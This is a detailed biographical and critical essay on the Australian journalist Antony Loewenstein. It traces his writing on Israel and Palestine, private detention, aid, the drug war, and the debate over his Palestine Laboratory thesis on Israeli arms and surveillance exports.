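# Antony Loewenstein: journalist, author and filmmaker

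## From Sydney journalism to My Israel Question, 2003–2012

Antony Loewenstein (born 1974) is an independent Australian-German journalist, author and documentary filmmaker who writes mostly about Israel and the Palestinians. Many readers know Loewenstein from *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), which argues that Israel tests weapons and surveillance technology on Palestinians and then sells them abroad. The book won Australia's Walkley Book Award. When it came out, Loewenstein had been arguing about Israel in public for twenty years, starting in Sydney with a dispute over a peace prize.

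Zionism is the movement for, and support of, a Jewish state in historic Palestine. The occupied Palestinian territories are the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and the Gaza Strip, which Israel has occupied since 1967. Loewenstein came to oppose both the occupation and Zionism. Some of his sharpest Jewish critics also oppose the Israeli settlements in the West Bank but remain Zionists, and much of the quarrel in these years was about that difference.

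Loewenstein argues as a Jew and draws on his family history. His paternal grandparents left Germany and Austria just before the Second World War, and many of their relatives died in the Holocaust. In a 2013 Guardian essay, he described taking German citizenship two years earlier as reclaiming a birthright, and called himself a non-practising Jewish atheist. He grew up in Melbourne and took an honours arts degree at Monash University, according to a 2006 Canberra Times article.

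### Webdiary and the Ashrawi prize

Loewenstein's early journalism appeared on Webdiary, a political forum on the Sydney Morning Herald's website. Fairfax, the newspaper's owner, had offered the political reporter Margo Kingston an online column in 2000, as No Fibs' *Margo Kingston* recounts, and she opened it to readers and outside writers. Loewenstein's own archive lists 22 Webdiary pieces from 18 August 2003 to 23 June 2004. They cover a political slush fund, asylum seekers on Manus Island, and above all the press and the Iraq war. *The New York Times' role in promoting war on Iraq* (2004), dated 23 March, began his column "Engineering consent," about the inner workings of big media.

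Loewenstein's post at Fairfax, if he held one, is unclear. A 2003 byline describes him only as a journalist based in Sydney, and Kingston later called him a columnist, so "regular contributor" is safer than "staff reporter". How the arrangement ended is also unclear. In a speech on Webdiary's break with Fairfax, Kingston (2006) said that senior managers had demanded the deletion of Loewenstein's archive without explanation to readers. She suspected political pressure but admitted she was guessing, and she had parted from the company on bad terms.

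Loewenstein became known through the controversy over the 2003 Sydney Peace Prize. The Sydney Peace Foundation, which is associated with the University of Sydney, chose the Palestinian politician Hanan Ashrawi, and the premier of New South Wales, Bob Carr, agreed to present the award. Jewish organisations objected. The Australian Jewish News argued that Carr would be endorsing Ashrawi's record, which it said included obstructing the Oslo peace agreements of the 1990s. Peter Wertheim, a former president of the state's Jewish Board of Deputies, called her "a rejectionist and a maximalist". Nearly 4,000 people signed a petition against the award. The Independent's *Award of peace prize to Palestinian activist divides Sydney* reported that Sydney's Lord Mayor, Lucy Turnbull, boycotted the ceremony although the city was a principal sponsor. The Forward's *No Appeasement on Ashrawi Award*, which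 defended the campaign against the award, listed the prime minister, John Howard, among the opponents.

In *Hanan Ashrawi and the Price of Dissent* (2003), an article for the American left-wing site ZNet, Loewenstein argued that the objectors were using the prize as a pretext. He wrote that they could not bear a Palestinian who put the Palestinian case well, and that their real aim was to strip that case of legitimacy. He had good grounds on some points. One columnist, Sam Lipski, accused Ashrawi of Holocaust denial and apologised a week later. But Loewenstein moved from "elements of the Jewish lobby" to "the Jewish community" as though they were the same people, and he ended by suggesting that the campaign served "Jewish supremacy". Critics held such wording against him for years.

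The campaign also went badly for its organisers. In *An Informed Outsider Assesses the Debacle*, Easson (2003) told readers of the Australian Jewish News that the visit had been disastrous for supporters of Israel, mainly because of "friendly fire". Kingston then asked Loewenstein for a chapter on the affair for *Not Happy, John!* (2004), a bestselling attack on the Howard government. Afterwards he received hate mail, and some relatives shunned him at family gatherings. In *A conversation with Antony Loewenstein*, he told the interviewer Melanie Book (2007) that this response helped prompt him to write a whole book.

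### The argument of My Israel Question

Melbourne University Publishing released *My Israel Question* in August 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. According to a reader's blog review (Bram, 2007), the book's four parts cover, in order, Loewenstein's upbringing and the Ashrawi affair; Zionism and antisemitism; lobby groups; and the media.

The personal part describes Loewenstein's liberal Jewish childhood, with Sunday school and Friday Sabbath dinners, and his growing sense that the lessons about Israel had "hoodwinked" him. He wanted to know why a Jew could not be both pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian. In early 2005 he spent more than a month in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, travelling from Tel Aviv and Jerusalem to Ramallah, Jenin and Hebron. He had dinner with Israeli relatives and met a man who had refused military service in the territories. He deliberately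 sought "alternative voices" for his interviews, including Israeli critics of the occupation such as the journalists Amira Hass and Gideon Levy.

Tamas Pataki laid out the book's historical argument in a review for Australian Book Review in October 2006. Loewenstein argues that the United Nations' 1947 plan to partition Palestine wronged the Palestinians, and that their expulsion began almost at once with the approval of Zionist leaders. He cites Benny Morris, an Israeli historian who uncovered much of that history and later defended the expulsions as necessary to create the state. Loewenstein argues that Israel has continued to confiscate land in the occupied territories since 1967, and that the occupation causes Palestinian resistance, which he considers legitimate. In his account, Israel treats each attack as a threat to its existence and responds with assassinations, house demolitions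 and barriers, which provoke more resistance. He calls the outcome an apartheid state.

A correspondent in Australian Book Review's *Letters* (2006) disputed the claim that the occupation started the conflict. The correspondent argued that the occupation began only in 1967, whereas the Palestine Liberation Organisation was founded in 1964 and Arab violence against Jewish communities began before 1948. The dates are correct, but the objection is weaker against Loewenstein because his account begins in 1947 rather than 1967. The violence before 1948 is still a problem for him.

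Loewenstein's account of the pro-Israel lobby is narrower than its reputation suggests. He told Book that Jews have every right to lobby and that he objected to intimidation. His main Australian example is the Australia/Israel and Jewish Affairs Council (AIJAC), an advocacy organisation. According to Loewenstein, AIJAC and others complain so persistently about critical coverage, especially on the public broadcasters ABC and SBS, that journalists wear down and start avoiding certain subjects, and editors decide not to run some stories.

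Pataki judged the book "largely true" but found the media chapters more persuasive than the political ones. Pataki thought the evidence that lobbyists had influenced the Howard government was "pretty slim", and that the government already agreed with them so fully that they had little to change. That seems right, but Loewenstein's own material also raises a doubt about the media claim. Carr told him that the lobby was producing "too much hostility among journalists", which sounds more like a backlash than silence. Both may happen at once, to different reporters, but the book would need evidence of specific dropped stories to show which is more common.

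The book does not try to give each side equal room. Loewenstein argues that balance should be judged across coverage over time, so a single work may properly counter the prevailing slant. That is a fair defence of taking a side, but a weaker defence of the omissions Pataki listed in an otherwise friendly review: the book barely mentions Palestinian suicide bombings and does not distinguish measures meant to oppress Palestinians from measures that protect Israelis against attack.

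*My Israel Question* sold well and made the shortlist for the 2007 New South Wales Premier's Literary Award. Loewenstein's *Bio* lists an updated edition in 2007, a third edition in 2009 and an Arabic translation in 2012.

### The reception

In mid-2005, before My Israel Question was published, the federal Labor MP Michael Danby urged its publisher to "drop this whole disgusting project". Peter Rodgers, who reviewed the book favourably for The Australian, noted that Danby had based this opinion on a six-part questionnaire Loewenstein sent while researching it. Danby also told Australians not to buy the book, and compared commissioning Loewenstein to hiring Pauline Hanson, an anti-immigration politician, to write about multiculturalism.

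In late July 2006 the Australian Jewish News ran a symposium, "Questioning Israel". New Matilda's *Who's Choosing Who* (2006), an article sympathetic to Loewenstein, quoted three of the contributors. Danny Ben-Moshe, an academic at Victoria University, wrote that the racism lay "in those who deny this right" (to Jewish statehood) and pointed out that other peoples have ethnic states. Peta Jones Pellach, an adult educator and self-described religious Zionist, argued that wanting to end all nation-states is at least consistent, but that anyone who wants to end only one is a racist. Philip Mendes, a social policy lecturer at Monash and a long-standing critic of the settlements, found the book one-sided but granted that "a fair bit of research" had gone into it.

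A week later the same newspaper published a harsher review by Jeremy Jones, who had led the Executive Council of Australian Jewry, the community's umbrella body, during the Ashrawi affair. Jones complained of "sloppiness" and wrote that antisemites were treating Loewenstein as a Jewish "useful idiot".

*Missed chance to deal fairly with an intractable issue*, Mendes's review for the Sydney Morning Herald, is the most useful of the hostile reviews because it can be checked. Mendes objected that the book turns a set of interest groups into "a unified and omnipotent cabal", in language that recalls old stereotypes about secret Jewish money, and that it leaves out the expulsion of Jews from Arab countries after 1948. He also listed errors, one of which is a matter of fact. Menachem Begin, the future Israeli prime minister, led the Irgun, not the Stern Gang, a rival underground group. Others,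 such as whether a particular Jewish organisation is moderate or hardline, are matters of opinion. Mendes agreed with some of Loewenstein's criticisms of AIJAC and said that many mainstream Australian Jews did too.

Loewenstein answered in The Australian on 7 August with *Room for a view?*, a piece about free speech. He quotes Danby and Jones at their most abusive, says that hundreds of people, Jewish and non-Jewish, had written to him wanting a more honest debate, and argues that offensive views should be rebutted rather than suppressed. This works very well against Danby but does not address the errors. When Book raised the complaints about his scholarship the following year, he said that the book was never meant to be academic, and that Jones's ideal text would be one "essentially written by an Israeli government". The first reply does not excuse the mistake about Begin's militia, since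 a journalist can get that right too.

Mendes also disputed the broader claim that Australian Jewish institutions silence dissent. In New Matilda's *Promoting Dissent and Debate*, he recalled that communal leaders had marginalised him for criticising Israel in the 1980s, but said the community had become more open since the Oslo agreement of 1993. The Australian Jewish News had commissioned pieces from four critics of the book and no supporters, but it had also printed an extract. On this evidence, Loewenstein was vilified, at times viciously, but still received a wide hearing.

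### Independent Australian Jewish Voices

The Lebanon war led other Jewish critics of Israel to organise. In February 2007 a group of British Jews, including the playwright Harold Pinter, launched Independent Jewish Voices. Loewenstein took up the idea with two academics at the University of New South Wales, Peter Slezak and James Levy. On 5 March they launched Independent Australian Jewish Voices with more than 120 signatories, including the philosopher Peter Singer and Loewenstein's publisher, Louise Adler.

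The declaration was mild. It recognised Israel's right to exist and the Palestinians' right to a homeland, condemned violence by all parties, and asked critics to answer dissent with arguments instead of labels such as "self-hating". The Age reported the launch under the headline "New group takes on Jewish lobby".

Community leaders objected more to the people behind the declaration than to its text. Colin Rubenstein, AIJAC's executive director, told Jason Frenkel of the Australian Jewish News that the coalition was "destructive" and that its talk of silencing was "inane and untrue". Grahame Leonard, then head of the Executive Council, conceded to Haviv Rettig of the Jerusalem Post that the declaration largely matched what most Australian Jews believed, but objected that well-meaning people had signed it without understanding the founders' agenda. Rubenstein cited Loewenstein as proof, because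 he wanted a binational state but had signed a text about two peoples' national aspirations.

That was nearly true of Loewenstein. Days later he told Green Left (*Loewenstein*, 2007) that readers had criticised *My Israel Question* for proposing two states, and that his view had changed in the year since. He said the expanding occupation was making a viable Palestinian state "nearly impossible". But he was speaking for himself. The signatories disagreed about the right outcome, and they included Hashomer Hatzair, a socialist Zionist youth movement that plainly did not want to abolish Israel. The group later condemned the Gaza war of 2008–09 as grossly disproportionate in a statement with 113 signatories, as reported by JTA, a Jewish news agency.

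### The Blogging Revolution and After Zionism

In his second book, *The Blogging Revolution* (2008), Loewenstein turned from Israel to online writing under repressive governments. He travelled to Iran, Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Cuba and China to meet people who wrote online, some at the risk of their lives. In his own summary, he concluded that the internet was weakening those governments' hold on information and that Western companies were helping them restrict it. An updated edition followed the Arab uprisings of 2011, which must have seemed to confirm the first conclusion. The second has held up better, and it anticipates his later work on who sells the tools of control.

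He returned to the subject of Israel in 2012 with *After Zionism*, a collection of essays he edited with the Palestinian writer Ahmed Moor. The book is about the one-state solution, in which Israelis and Palestinians would live with equal rights in a single state instead of two separate ones. Its contributors, who include the Palestinian campaigner Omar Barghouti, the Israeli historian Ilan Pappé and the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, explore several forms such a state might take.

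Loewenstein had already made both parts of the case, one about principle and the other about territory. He told New Matilda in 2006 that a Jewish state cannot by definition be a democracy, any more than an Islamic or Christian one can. His example was a law that denied full citizenship rights to Palestinians who married Israelis, while Jews anywhere in the world could claim them. The territorial argument is that a Palestinian state needs land that settlements keep taking, so by 2012 the editors held that it was too late for two states.

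The first half still faces Ben-Moshe's reply that, if other peoples may have ethnic states, an objection to Israel needs a reason specific to Israel. Loewenstein's reason is the treatment of Palestinians, but a Zionist who opposes the settlements, as Mendes does, can share that complaint and still want two states. The second half is stronger, because the settlements did keep growing. But if two states have become impractical, it doesn't follow that one state is practical, and in 2007 Loewenstein acknowledged that many Israelis and Palestinians seemed to prefer two. The 2024 edition, with a new preface, argues that the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and Israel's devastation of Gaza have made the question more urgent. Those events have probably also made it harder to imagine the two peoples agreeing to share a state.

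## Reporting on privatised war, the drug trade and East Jerusalem, 2013–2022

For several years following *After Zionism*, Loewenstein's books were mostly about other countries. Working as a freelancer, he would pick a theme, interview people affected by it in several countries, sell articles along the way, and then turn the same material into a book and sometimes a film. The first of these projects was about disaster capitalism, a phrase he took from the Canadian writer Naomi Klein and used for private profit from war, catastrophe, aid and detention. It produced two overlapping books and a documentary.

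*Profits of Doom* (2013) covers immigration detention in Western Australia and on Christmas Island, and a fight over a gas project in the Kimberley. It also covers Papua New Guinea, Haiti, Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Disaster Capitalism* (2015), written for the international publisher Verso, covers much of the same material and adds Greece, Britain and the United States.

### The argument about companies

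In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), Klein argued that powerful businesses exploit wars and disasters. Loewenstein widened the idea to include companies that help prolong a crisis and then offer themselves as its only solution. His main examples are the British contractors G4S and Serco, which run prisons and detention centres, and the American military contractor Halliburton.

He argues that a company that does such work for a government earns more as the work grows, so it has a reason to want more prisoners, refugees or wars. The government gains what he calls "a convenient scapegoat for systemic failures", as Virginia Lloyd noted in her review of *Profits of Doom* for Australian Book Review. Commercial secrecy makes it hard for voters to find out what the company or the government is doing.

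There is good evidence for the incentive. Corrections Corporation of America, then the largest private prison company in the United States, offered to buy prisons from 48 states if the states kept them 90 per cent full for 20 years. In Afghanistan, Loewenstein interviewed "Jack", the British managing director of a private military company, who said his firm "survives off chaos" and would go wherever it could make money. Reviewing *Disaster Capitalism* for The Guardian, Owen Hatherley said such interviews were a major strength of the book because Loewenstein lets cynical people speak for themselves.

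But Loewenstein also makes two much larger claims, that wars are often fought chiefly to open new markets and that the corporation is now more powerful than the nation-state. Von Meding (2016) quotes both with approval in *Exposing the profiteers of globalisation, disaster, conflict and detention*. Jack's candour doesn't establish either claim; a contractor may hope that a war continues without having had any part in starting it.

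Miriam Cosic, in The Australian, found some of the numbers in *Profits of Doom* "shaky". Loewenstein wrote that the United States had six million people in jail, more than Stalin's Gulag held at its height. His source, a New Yorker article, had counted everyone under the control of the criminal justice system, including people on probation and parole. A little over two million were behind bars. Cosic complained of the author's "missionary zeal" but still called the book important reading. The trade magazine Books+Publishing (2013) was less favourable, judging the book to be a series of journalistic pieces without the kind of substantial economic thesis Klein had offered.

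### Inside the Curtin detention centre

The Curtin detention centre held asylum seekers on an air force base in the Western Australian desert, and Serco ran it for the government. Loewenstein first reported on it for the news site Crikey. He spent four days in Derby, the nearest town, and went to the centre each day in heat of about 40 degrees. Visitors had to apply to Serco in advance and name the detainees they wanted to see. He wrote that one employee promised him more interviews for the next day, but another then refused them on "security" grounds. He was told that staff were too busy to find the men, but he saw employees sitting around strumming a guitar.

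Curtin held about 900 men at the time. Two Tamils from Sri Lanka told Loewenstein that someone attempted self-harm or suicide every day. A guard named Brian said that the detainees got food and lawyers while the guards put up with abuse and assaults. An extract from *Profits of Doom* introduced two Tamil men, Agilan and Ajinth, who had spent 19 and 22 months in detention. They said that some guards were very kind and others told them to go back to their own countries. Serco had organised cricket matches against the Derby team and taken detainees on an outing to the old Derby jail. Loewenstein noticed a young guard disinfecting his hands after shaking hands with the detainees.

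With the journalists Paul Farrell and Marni Cordell, Loewenstein used freedom of information law to obtain Serco's 2009 contract with the Immigration Department, and New Matilda published it. *The detention business*, a notice from UTS, the Sydney university where he was a research associate, put the contract's value at $712 million. Loewenstein and Farrell reported that guards could start work without a formal security qualification and had six months to obtain a basic certificate. In a companion article, they reported that the contract let the department audit Serco but did not require regular or independent audits.

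New Matilda and UTS both made stronger claims than this about training. UTS wrote that guards received no initial training. But according to the Department of Immigration and Citizenship's *Question Taken on Notice* (2011), a written answer to a senator, all new Serco staff took a mandatory course before starting and then worked beside a mentor for three to four weeks, while subcontractors' staff took a shorter course. The department's answer is compatible with the contract if Serco trained people whom the contract did not oblige it to train. The contract is therefore evidence of weak requirements, but it does not show what training guards received in practice. At an inquest into a suicide at the Villawood centre in Sydney, however, a psychiatrist testified that the staff dealing with the man had lacked the training to recognise what was happening.

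An Australian parliamentary committee later agreed that Serco's performance could improve and that parts of its contract needed revisiting. It added that oversight bodies, the department and Serco itself had already raised most of these problems, and that Serco had faced a sharp rise in detainee numbers in 2010–2011. The committee's findings support Loewenstein's reporting but make the system look less secretive than he suggests. Serco had also been fined nearly $15 million for failing to care properly for asylum seekers, but according to Lloyd, leaked Serco documents in the book describe staff leaving mistakes unreported to avoid penalties.

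Poor care and thin staffing at Curtin plausibly came from the profit motive, but the men's worst complaint was about how long they were detained, which the government decided. Detention was mandatory, and some men whom Australia had already recognised as refugees were waiting indefinitely for a security clearance from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, with no right of appeal. A public service running the same policy would have held them just as long. Curtin therefore fits Loewenstein's idea of the contractor as scapegoat quite well, but it fits badly with the claim that companies now dictate to states, since the state made the policy, signed the contract and imposed the fines.

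Lloyd also rejected what she saw as the book's assumption that all outsourcing is potentially corrupt, and gave rubbish collection as a harmless example. She is right about rubbish collection, but outsourcing detention is harder to defend, because few voters will ever see inside a desert camp, while householders notice when their bins aren't emptied.

### Bougainville, Haiti and the film

Loewenstein twice visited Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea. A subsidiary of the mining company Rio Tinto had run the Panguna copper and gold mine there from 1972 until 1989, when local people forced it to close. A decade of war followed, killing up to 20,000 people, according to *The making of Ophir* (Bacon and Gooch, 2021), an article about documentary-making on the island.

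Loewenstein was by then a columnist for The Guardian, and at one stage he wrote weekly. In his December column *Bougainville mine* (Loewenstein, 2013), he argued that Australia and the mining industry were preparing to reopen the Panguna mine without listening to the people who lived beside it. One resident, Theonila Roka, told him that most people grew their own food and that Bougainville did not need mining to become independent. Sam Kauona, a former resistance leader, also opposed reopening the mine.

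Loewenstein criticises Australia for what it funded in Bougainville. Its aid agency, AusAID, paid for a 2013 reconciliation meeting that discussed reopening the mine. Australian funds also paid Anthony Regan, an Australian lawyer and academic, to help draft Bougainville's new mining law. *Disaster Capitalism* cites official documents showing that Regan received $968,120 between 2010 and 2014. The book's account of local opinion relies partly on a survey by the advocacy group Jubilee Australia, in which nearly all of the several dozen villagers opposed reopening the mine.

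Regan denied that the law lacked proper consultation. Bacon and Gooch report that in a long 2017 essay he accused Loewenstein and other outsiders of being unrealistic about the island's need for large-scale mining. Bacon and Gooch are right that the payments deserved the publicity, but the payments don't show that Regan's advice was wrong. Loewenstein's sample is also a problem because, by his own account in the Guardian column, he spent most of his time with communities near the old mine and its waste, the people with most reason to oppose it. Hatherley found the chapter "a little too neat" because it offered only a choice between Rio Tinto and subsistence farming.

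Later events have not settled the matter. *Panguna mine at centre of bloody Bougainville conflict set to reopen* (Jorari, 2022) reported that local landowners had agreed to reopening. By 2026, according to National Indigenous Times' *Panguna* coverage, traditional landowners were demanding a halt to it, and Roka, now Theonila Roka Matbob, had won an international environmental prize for her campaign over the mine. Loewenstein was right about the pollution. An investigation published by the Human Rights Law Centre confirmed major environmental damage and life-threatening risks. He was less reliable on what Bougainvilleans as a whole wanted, because they disagreed.

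The film *Disaster Capitalism* (2018) returns to Bougainville, Haiti and Afghanistan. Thor Neureiter, a video director at Columbia University, directed it, and Loewenstein wrote and narrated it. They began filming in 2011, while Loewenstein was researching the book, and went back to the three places over six years. The film opens with security-camera footage of the 2010 Haiti earthquake.

In his work on Haiti, Loewenstein criticises the way relief became a business. Three weeks after the earthquake, the American ambassador sent Washington a cable headed "The gold rush is on". Cosic noted that, according to the newspaper story that quotation came from, Haitian firms had received just 2.5 per cent of nearly $200 million in American relief and reconstruction contracts. Loewenstein also investigated industrial parks that promised Haitians jobs. A later Worker Rights Consortium report, which he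 cited on his website, found that garment workers at one of them, Caracol, were earning 34 per cent less than the legal minimum wage.

Loewenstein told Crikey that the film examines how "certain conditions are designed to keep poor countries poor". In the same interview he gave a simpler explanation, that Western politicians face almost no consequences when aid fails because nobody loses a seat over Afghanistan. That would account for decades of waste without anyone having designed it. The film's three examples of aid going badly also can't show what aid does in general. His recommendation that donors first ask local people what they want holds whichever explanation is right.

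### The war on drugs

*Pills, Powder and Smoke* (2019) applies the same method to drug prohibition. Loewenstein reported from Honduras, Guinea-Bissau, the Philippines, Britain, the United States and Australia. He argues that governments should legalise and regulate all drugs, and would prefer a state monopoly on making and selling them. Alessandro Ford (2020), reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, found the preference for a monopoly understandable, given how quickly corporations were taking over the legal cannabis trade.

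Some of the strongest reporting is in the chapter on the Philippines, which gives a close view of how Rodrigo Duterte's campaign of killing drug users and sellers worked on the street. Duterte began the campaign after winning the presidency in 2016. In Binondo, a poor district of Manila, an informant told Loewenstein that the violence had killed 1,000 people there since the election, though this is only one informant's figure. In nearby Quezon City, Loewenstein spent a night with the "nightcrawlers", photojournalists who race to each new body.

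The Irish Times' review of *Pills, Powder and Smoke* found the book's first claim, that the war on drugs has failed, irrefutable. Loewenstein also argues that it was always a "phoney war", meant to control parts of the American population, manage client states and enrich the defence industry. The best evidence for this is a 1994 interview in which John Ehrlichman, a former adviser to President Nixon, said that the real targets had been black people and the anti-war left. The reviewer objected that Loewenstein confuses the effects of a policy with its intent.

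That criticism is correct, and it applies to the disaster capitalism books too. Ehrlichman was describing Nixon's domestic politics, so even if he told the truth, his account does little to explain why later governments sent money and weapons to Honduras. Loewenstein could have dropped the second half without much loss, because if prohibition kills people and fails to reduce drug use, that is a reason to change it whatever its original purpose.

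Loewenstein would have the state sell heroin instead. He cites Portugal, where heroin use collapsed after the country decriminalised drugs in 2001, but he did not report from there. Decriminalising drug use is also different from having the state sell heroin, so Portugal only partly supports his proposal. Publishers Weekly (2019) thought he weakened his recommendations by asserting that drug taking has "no negative consequences" for the vast bulk of people, in a book full of interviews with people struggling with addiction.

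Loewenstein also covered the subject for television in *West Africa's Opioid Crisis* (2019), which he made for Al Jazeera English with the South African filmmaker Naashon Zalk. It is about the abuse of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in Nigeria and elsewhere in Africa.

### East Jerusalem and after

Loewenstein worked from South Sudan in 2015 and from East Jerusalem between 2016 and 2020. His time in East Jerusalem influenced the drugs book. Ford complained about "regular updates from the Jerusalem-based journalist" on Israeli weapons sales to various dictators, which seemed to have little to do with drugs. The arms trade was becoming a separate subject for Loewenstein, and a 2019 essay in The New York Review of Books partly inspired *The Palestine Laboratory*.

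That year he also won the Jerusalem (Al Quds) Peace Prize, which the Australia Palestine Advocacy Network gives to individuals who advocate Palestinian freedom and self-determination. Loewenstein has never claimed to be neutral, and Ford admired him for accepting that people might call him an advocate.

In 2020 he and the journalist Olivia Rosenman made *The Conspiracy Virus*, a podcast series about Covid-19, vaccines and climate change. He made another Al Jazeera English documentary, *Under the Cover of Covid* (2021), with the British filmmaker Dan Davies, about the threat to civil rights during the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 he worked with the Melbourne artist Tia Kass and Afghans around the world on *Twenty Years*, a project about the legacy of the war in Afghanistan. In 2021 he and the investigative journalist Peter Cronau founded Declassified Australia, a news website that investigates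 Australia's often secretive dealings with other countries.

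## The Palestine Laboratory: the argument, the evidence and the critics

Loewenstein (2019) wrote in the New York Review of Books that Israel had spent half a century learning to watch and control Palestinians, and was now selling that knowledge to governments managing resistance of their own. That essay, *Exporting the Technology of Occupation*, was behind his book *The Palestine Laboratory*, published in 2023 by Verso internationally and Scribe in Australia. In the book, he set the argument in a long history of Israeli arms dealing.

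The argument, which critics call the laboratory thesis, has four steps. Israeli forces use a weapon or surveillance tool on Palestinians. The maker advertises it as battle-tested. The Israeli government licenses the export. The sale earns money and wins Israel goodwill, which makes the buyer less likely to object to the occupation.

In *The Technology of Occupation Has Become One of Israel's Main Exports*, Loewenstein put the number of countries buying such tools at more than 130. But in a podcast debate, Jewish Currents' *Debating the "Palestine Laboratory"* (2025), he explained that between 125 and 140 countries had bought some surveillance technology, weapons or training from Israel over 50 or 60 years, and that some of the contracts were very small. Many of those purchases may have had nothing to do with Palestinians.

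Loewenstein's evidence is much better on some questions than on others. Whether Israel used a tool on Palestinians is a separate question from whether that use helped to sell the tool and whether the tool works as advertised.

### Use on Palestinians

There is little doubt that Israel uses such tools on Palestinians. In the West Bank city of Hebron, soldiers use a facial recognition system called Blue Wolf to scan people's faces at checkpoints and store the images without their consent. Mairav Zonszein (2023), an analyst at the International Crisis Group, singled out this case and the drones that Israel first used in Gaza to drop tear gas. In her review for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians*, she found Loewenstein's main argument persuasive. But Blue Wolf is an army system, so it is an example of control, not export.

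Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known product in the book, but it fits the thesis less well. Its first major customer, in 2011, was the Mexican government, according to a review of the book in The Conversation. Loewenstein said in the podcast debate that Pegasus became so popular because governments had used it against so many dissidents and journalists around the world that buyers thought it worked. By that account, its reputation came from its use abroad. Its connection to the occupation is mostly through people, since Israel's surveillance start-ups draw on the expertise of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit.

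In *How Israel-Haters Use a False Framework to Spread Their Hate*, the pseudonymous pro-Israel blogger Elder of Ziyon (2019) accepted most of the facts in the 2019 essay but disputed the motive. He argued that Israel developed these tools because its enemies, Palestinians among them, had spent decades trying to destroy it. His best example was Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets fired from Gaza and which the essay never mentioned. He conceded that selling hacking tools to repressive governments raises "a reasonable question", but said that every Western power sells such things.

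The omission of Iron Dome matters because missile, rocket and air defence systems made up 29 per cent of Israeli defence exports in 2025, more than any other category, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). Drones made up 4 per cent, and intelligence, information and cyber systems 2 per cent, so the tools that best fit Loewenstein's description are a small part of the trade, at least by value. However, self-defence is a less convincing explanation for photographing everyone who walks through a checkpoint in Hebron than it is for Iron Dome.

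Zonszein complained instead that Loewenstein should have talked to more of the people being watched. He writes that many Palestinians don't know that private companies now run parts of the occupation, because it makes no difference to them who harasses them. She noted that he cites only one Palestinian to support this generalisation. That is weak support in a book about what Israel does to Palestinians, though the evidence on Blue Wolf and the drones doesn't depend on that claim.

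### Whether that use sells the product

Here Loewenstein relies heavily on what sellers say, and some of them are very frank. Saar Korush, a former chief executive of Magal Security Systems, which built the fence around parts of Gaza, told Bloomberg that Gaza was a showroom for the fence and that customers liked that it was battle-tested. Magal then bid for work on President Trump's wall on the Mexican border. The tear-gas drone, called "Sea of Tears", brought its maker hundreds of orders soon after Israel used it on protesters at the Gaza fence, according to the Israeli website Ynet. The drone's history comes close to the full sequence that Loewenstein describes, although he does not say who placed the orders.

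The Israeli government makes the same claim. When the Ministry of Defense announced the 2025 figures, it credited the "combat-proven performance" of Israeli systems. The defence minister, Israel Katz, saw "a clear and unmistakable thread" between the army's achievements and the export record, and named Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and Yemen. But the ministry's statement does not distinguish fighting Iran or Hezbollah from testing equipment on people under occupation. Israel's interception of Iranian missiles may impress a buyer, but it does not show how equipment performed in Hebron.

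Export totals don't settle the matter either. The book says that Israeli arms sales reached a record $11.3 billion in 2021, up 55 per cent in two years. The latest official figure is $19.2 billion for 2025, the fifth record in a row and 70 per cent above the book's figure. Both figures count contracts signed, not weapons delivered. The 55 per cent rise looks less dramatic given that exports had fallen from $9.4 billion in 2017 to $7.3 billion in 2019, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026). The ministry now puts the 2021 total at $11.4 billion, 22 per cent above 2017.

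The growth also has simpler explanations. Yair Kulas, who heads the ministry's export directorate, said that many countries had raised their defence budgets, and the ministry's director general partly credited lighter regulation. Europe bought 36 per cent of the 2025 total, more than any other region.

In a 2019 essay, Loewenstein quoted Shir Hever, an expert on the Israeli arms trade who doubted the slogan. Hever told him that dealers were frustrated because customers saw Israeli products failing to stop Palestinian resistance. He asked why buyers should think Israeli arms were special when Russia was selling equipment battle-tested in Syria. He also thought the industry was in decline. The official totals were falling at the time, but they have since set five straight records.

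Rhys Machold, who teaches international relations at the University of Glasgow, has developed the most thorough objection. His article *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (2018) came out five years before the book, when critics of Israel were already using the laboratory metaphor. According to Hever's review of Machold's later work, Machold interviewed representatives of Israeli security companies and concluded that activists were repeating the companies' sales talk. The companies want customers to believe that the occupation has made their products better than anyone else's, and campaigners who warn that Israel has perfected repression in Gaza spread the same message. Machold prefers the metaphor of a factory, which produces the appearance of security along with the equipment.

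Machold took this further in *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (Jewish Currents, 2025), arguing that Israel's reputation for ingenuity hides its dependence on the West. The United States has given Israel $174 billion since its founding, and even the Merkava tank, supposedly an Israeli design, needs an American engine and transmission. When he debated Loewenstein that December, he pointed out that Germany and Italy export more arms than Israel and that Spain comes just behind it. None of them has fought a major war in a long time, so he questioned whether a country needs a "laboratory" to succeed as an arms exporter.

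Loewenstein replied that not every arms industry needs one, and that the United States had used Afghanistan and Iraq in the same way. He added that some governments buy from Israel hoping to get closer to Washington. That motive is plausible, but it weakens his case, because a government that buys for that reason doesn't much care what Israel tested on Palestinians.

He also said that the laboratory had never been only about advanced technology. Part of what Israel offers, in his view, is "getting away with it". Other governments admire a state that has kept up an occupation for decades without being punished, and would like to do the same to minorities of their own. Machold largely agreed with him on this point. But because a company can't test and sell impunity, including it in the thesis helps explain why some leaders admire Israel while making the thesis less useful for explaining why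 they buy a particular drone.

### Licences and allies

Loewenstein has good grounds for treating arms exports as government policy. Under a 2007 law, the Defense Export Control Agency, part of the defence ministry, controls exports of military equipment, knowledge and services. The agency's *Message from Director* describes its work as balancing national security, political considerations and international commitments against the needs of industry. According to The Conversation's reviewer, the government has approved every defence deal brought to it since 2007, although companies presumably don't bring deals they expect it to refuse. NSO Group is formally private, but the ministry can veto its shareholders and controls its technology.

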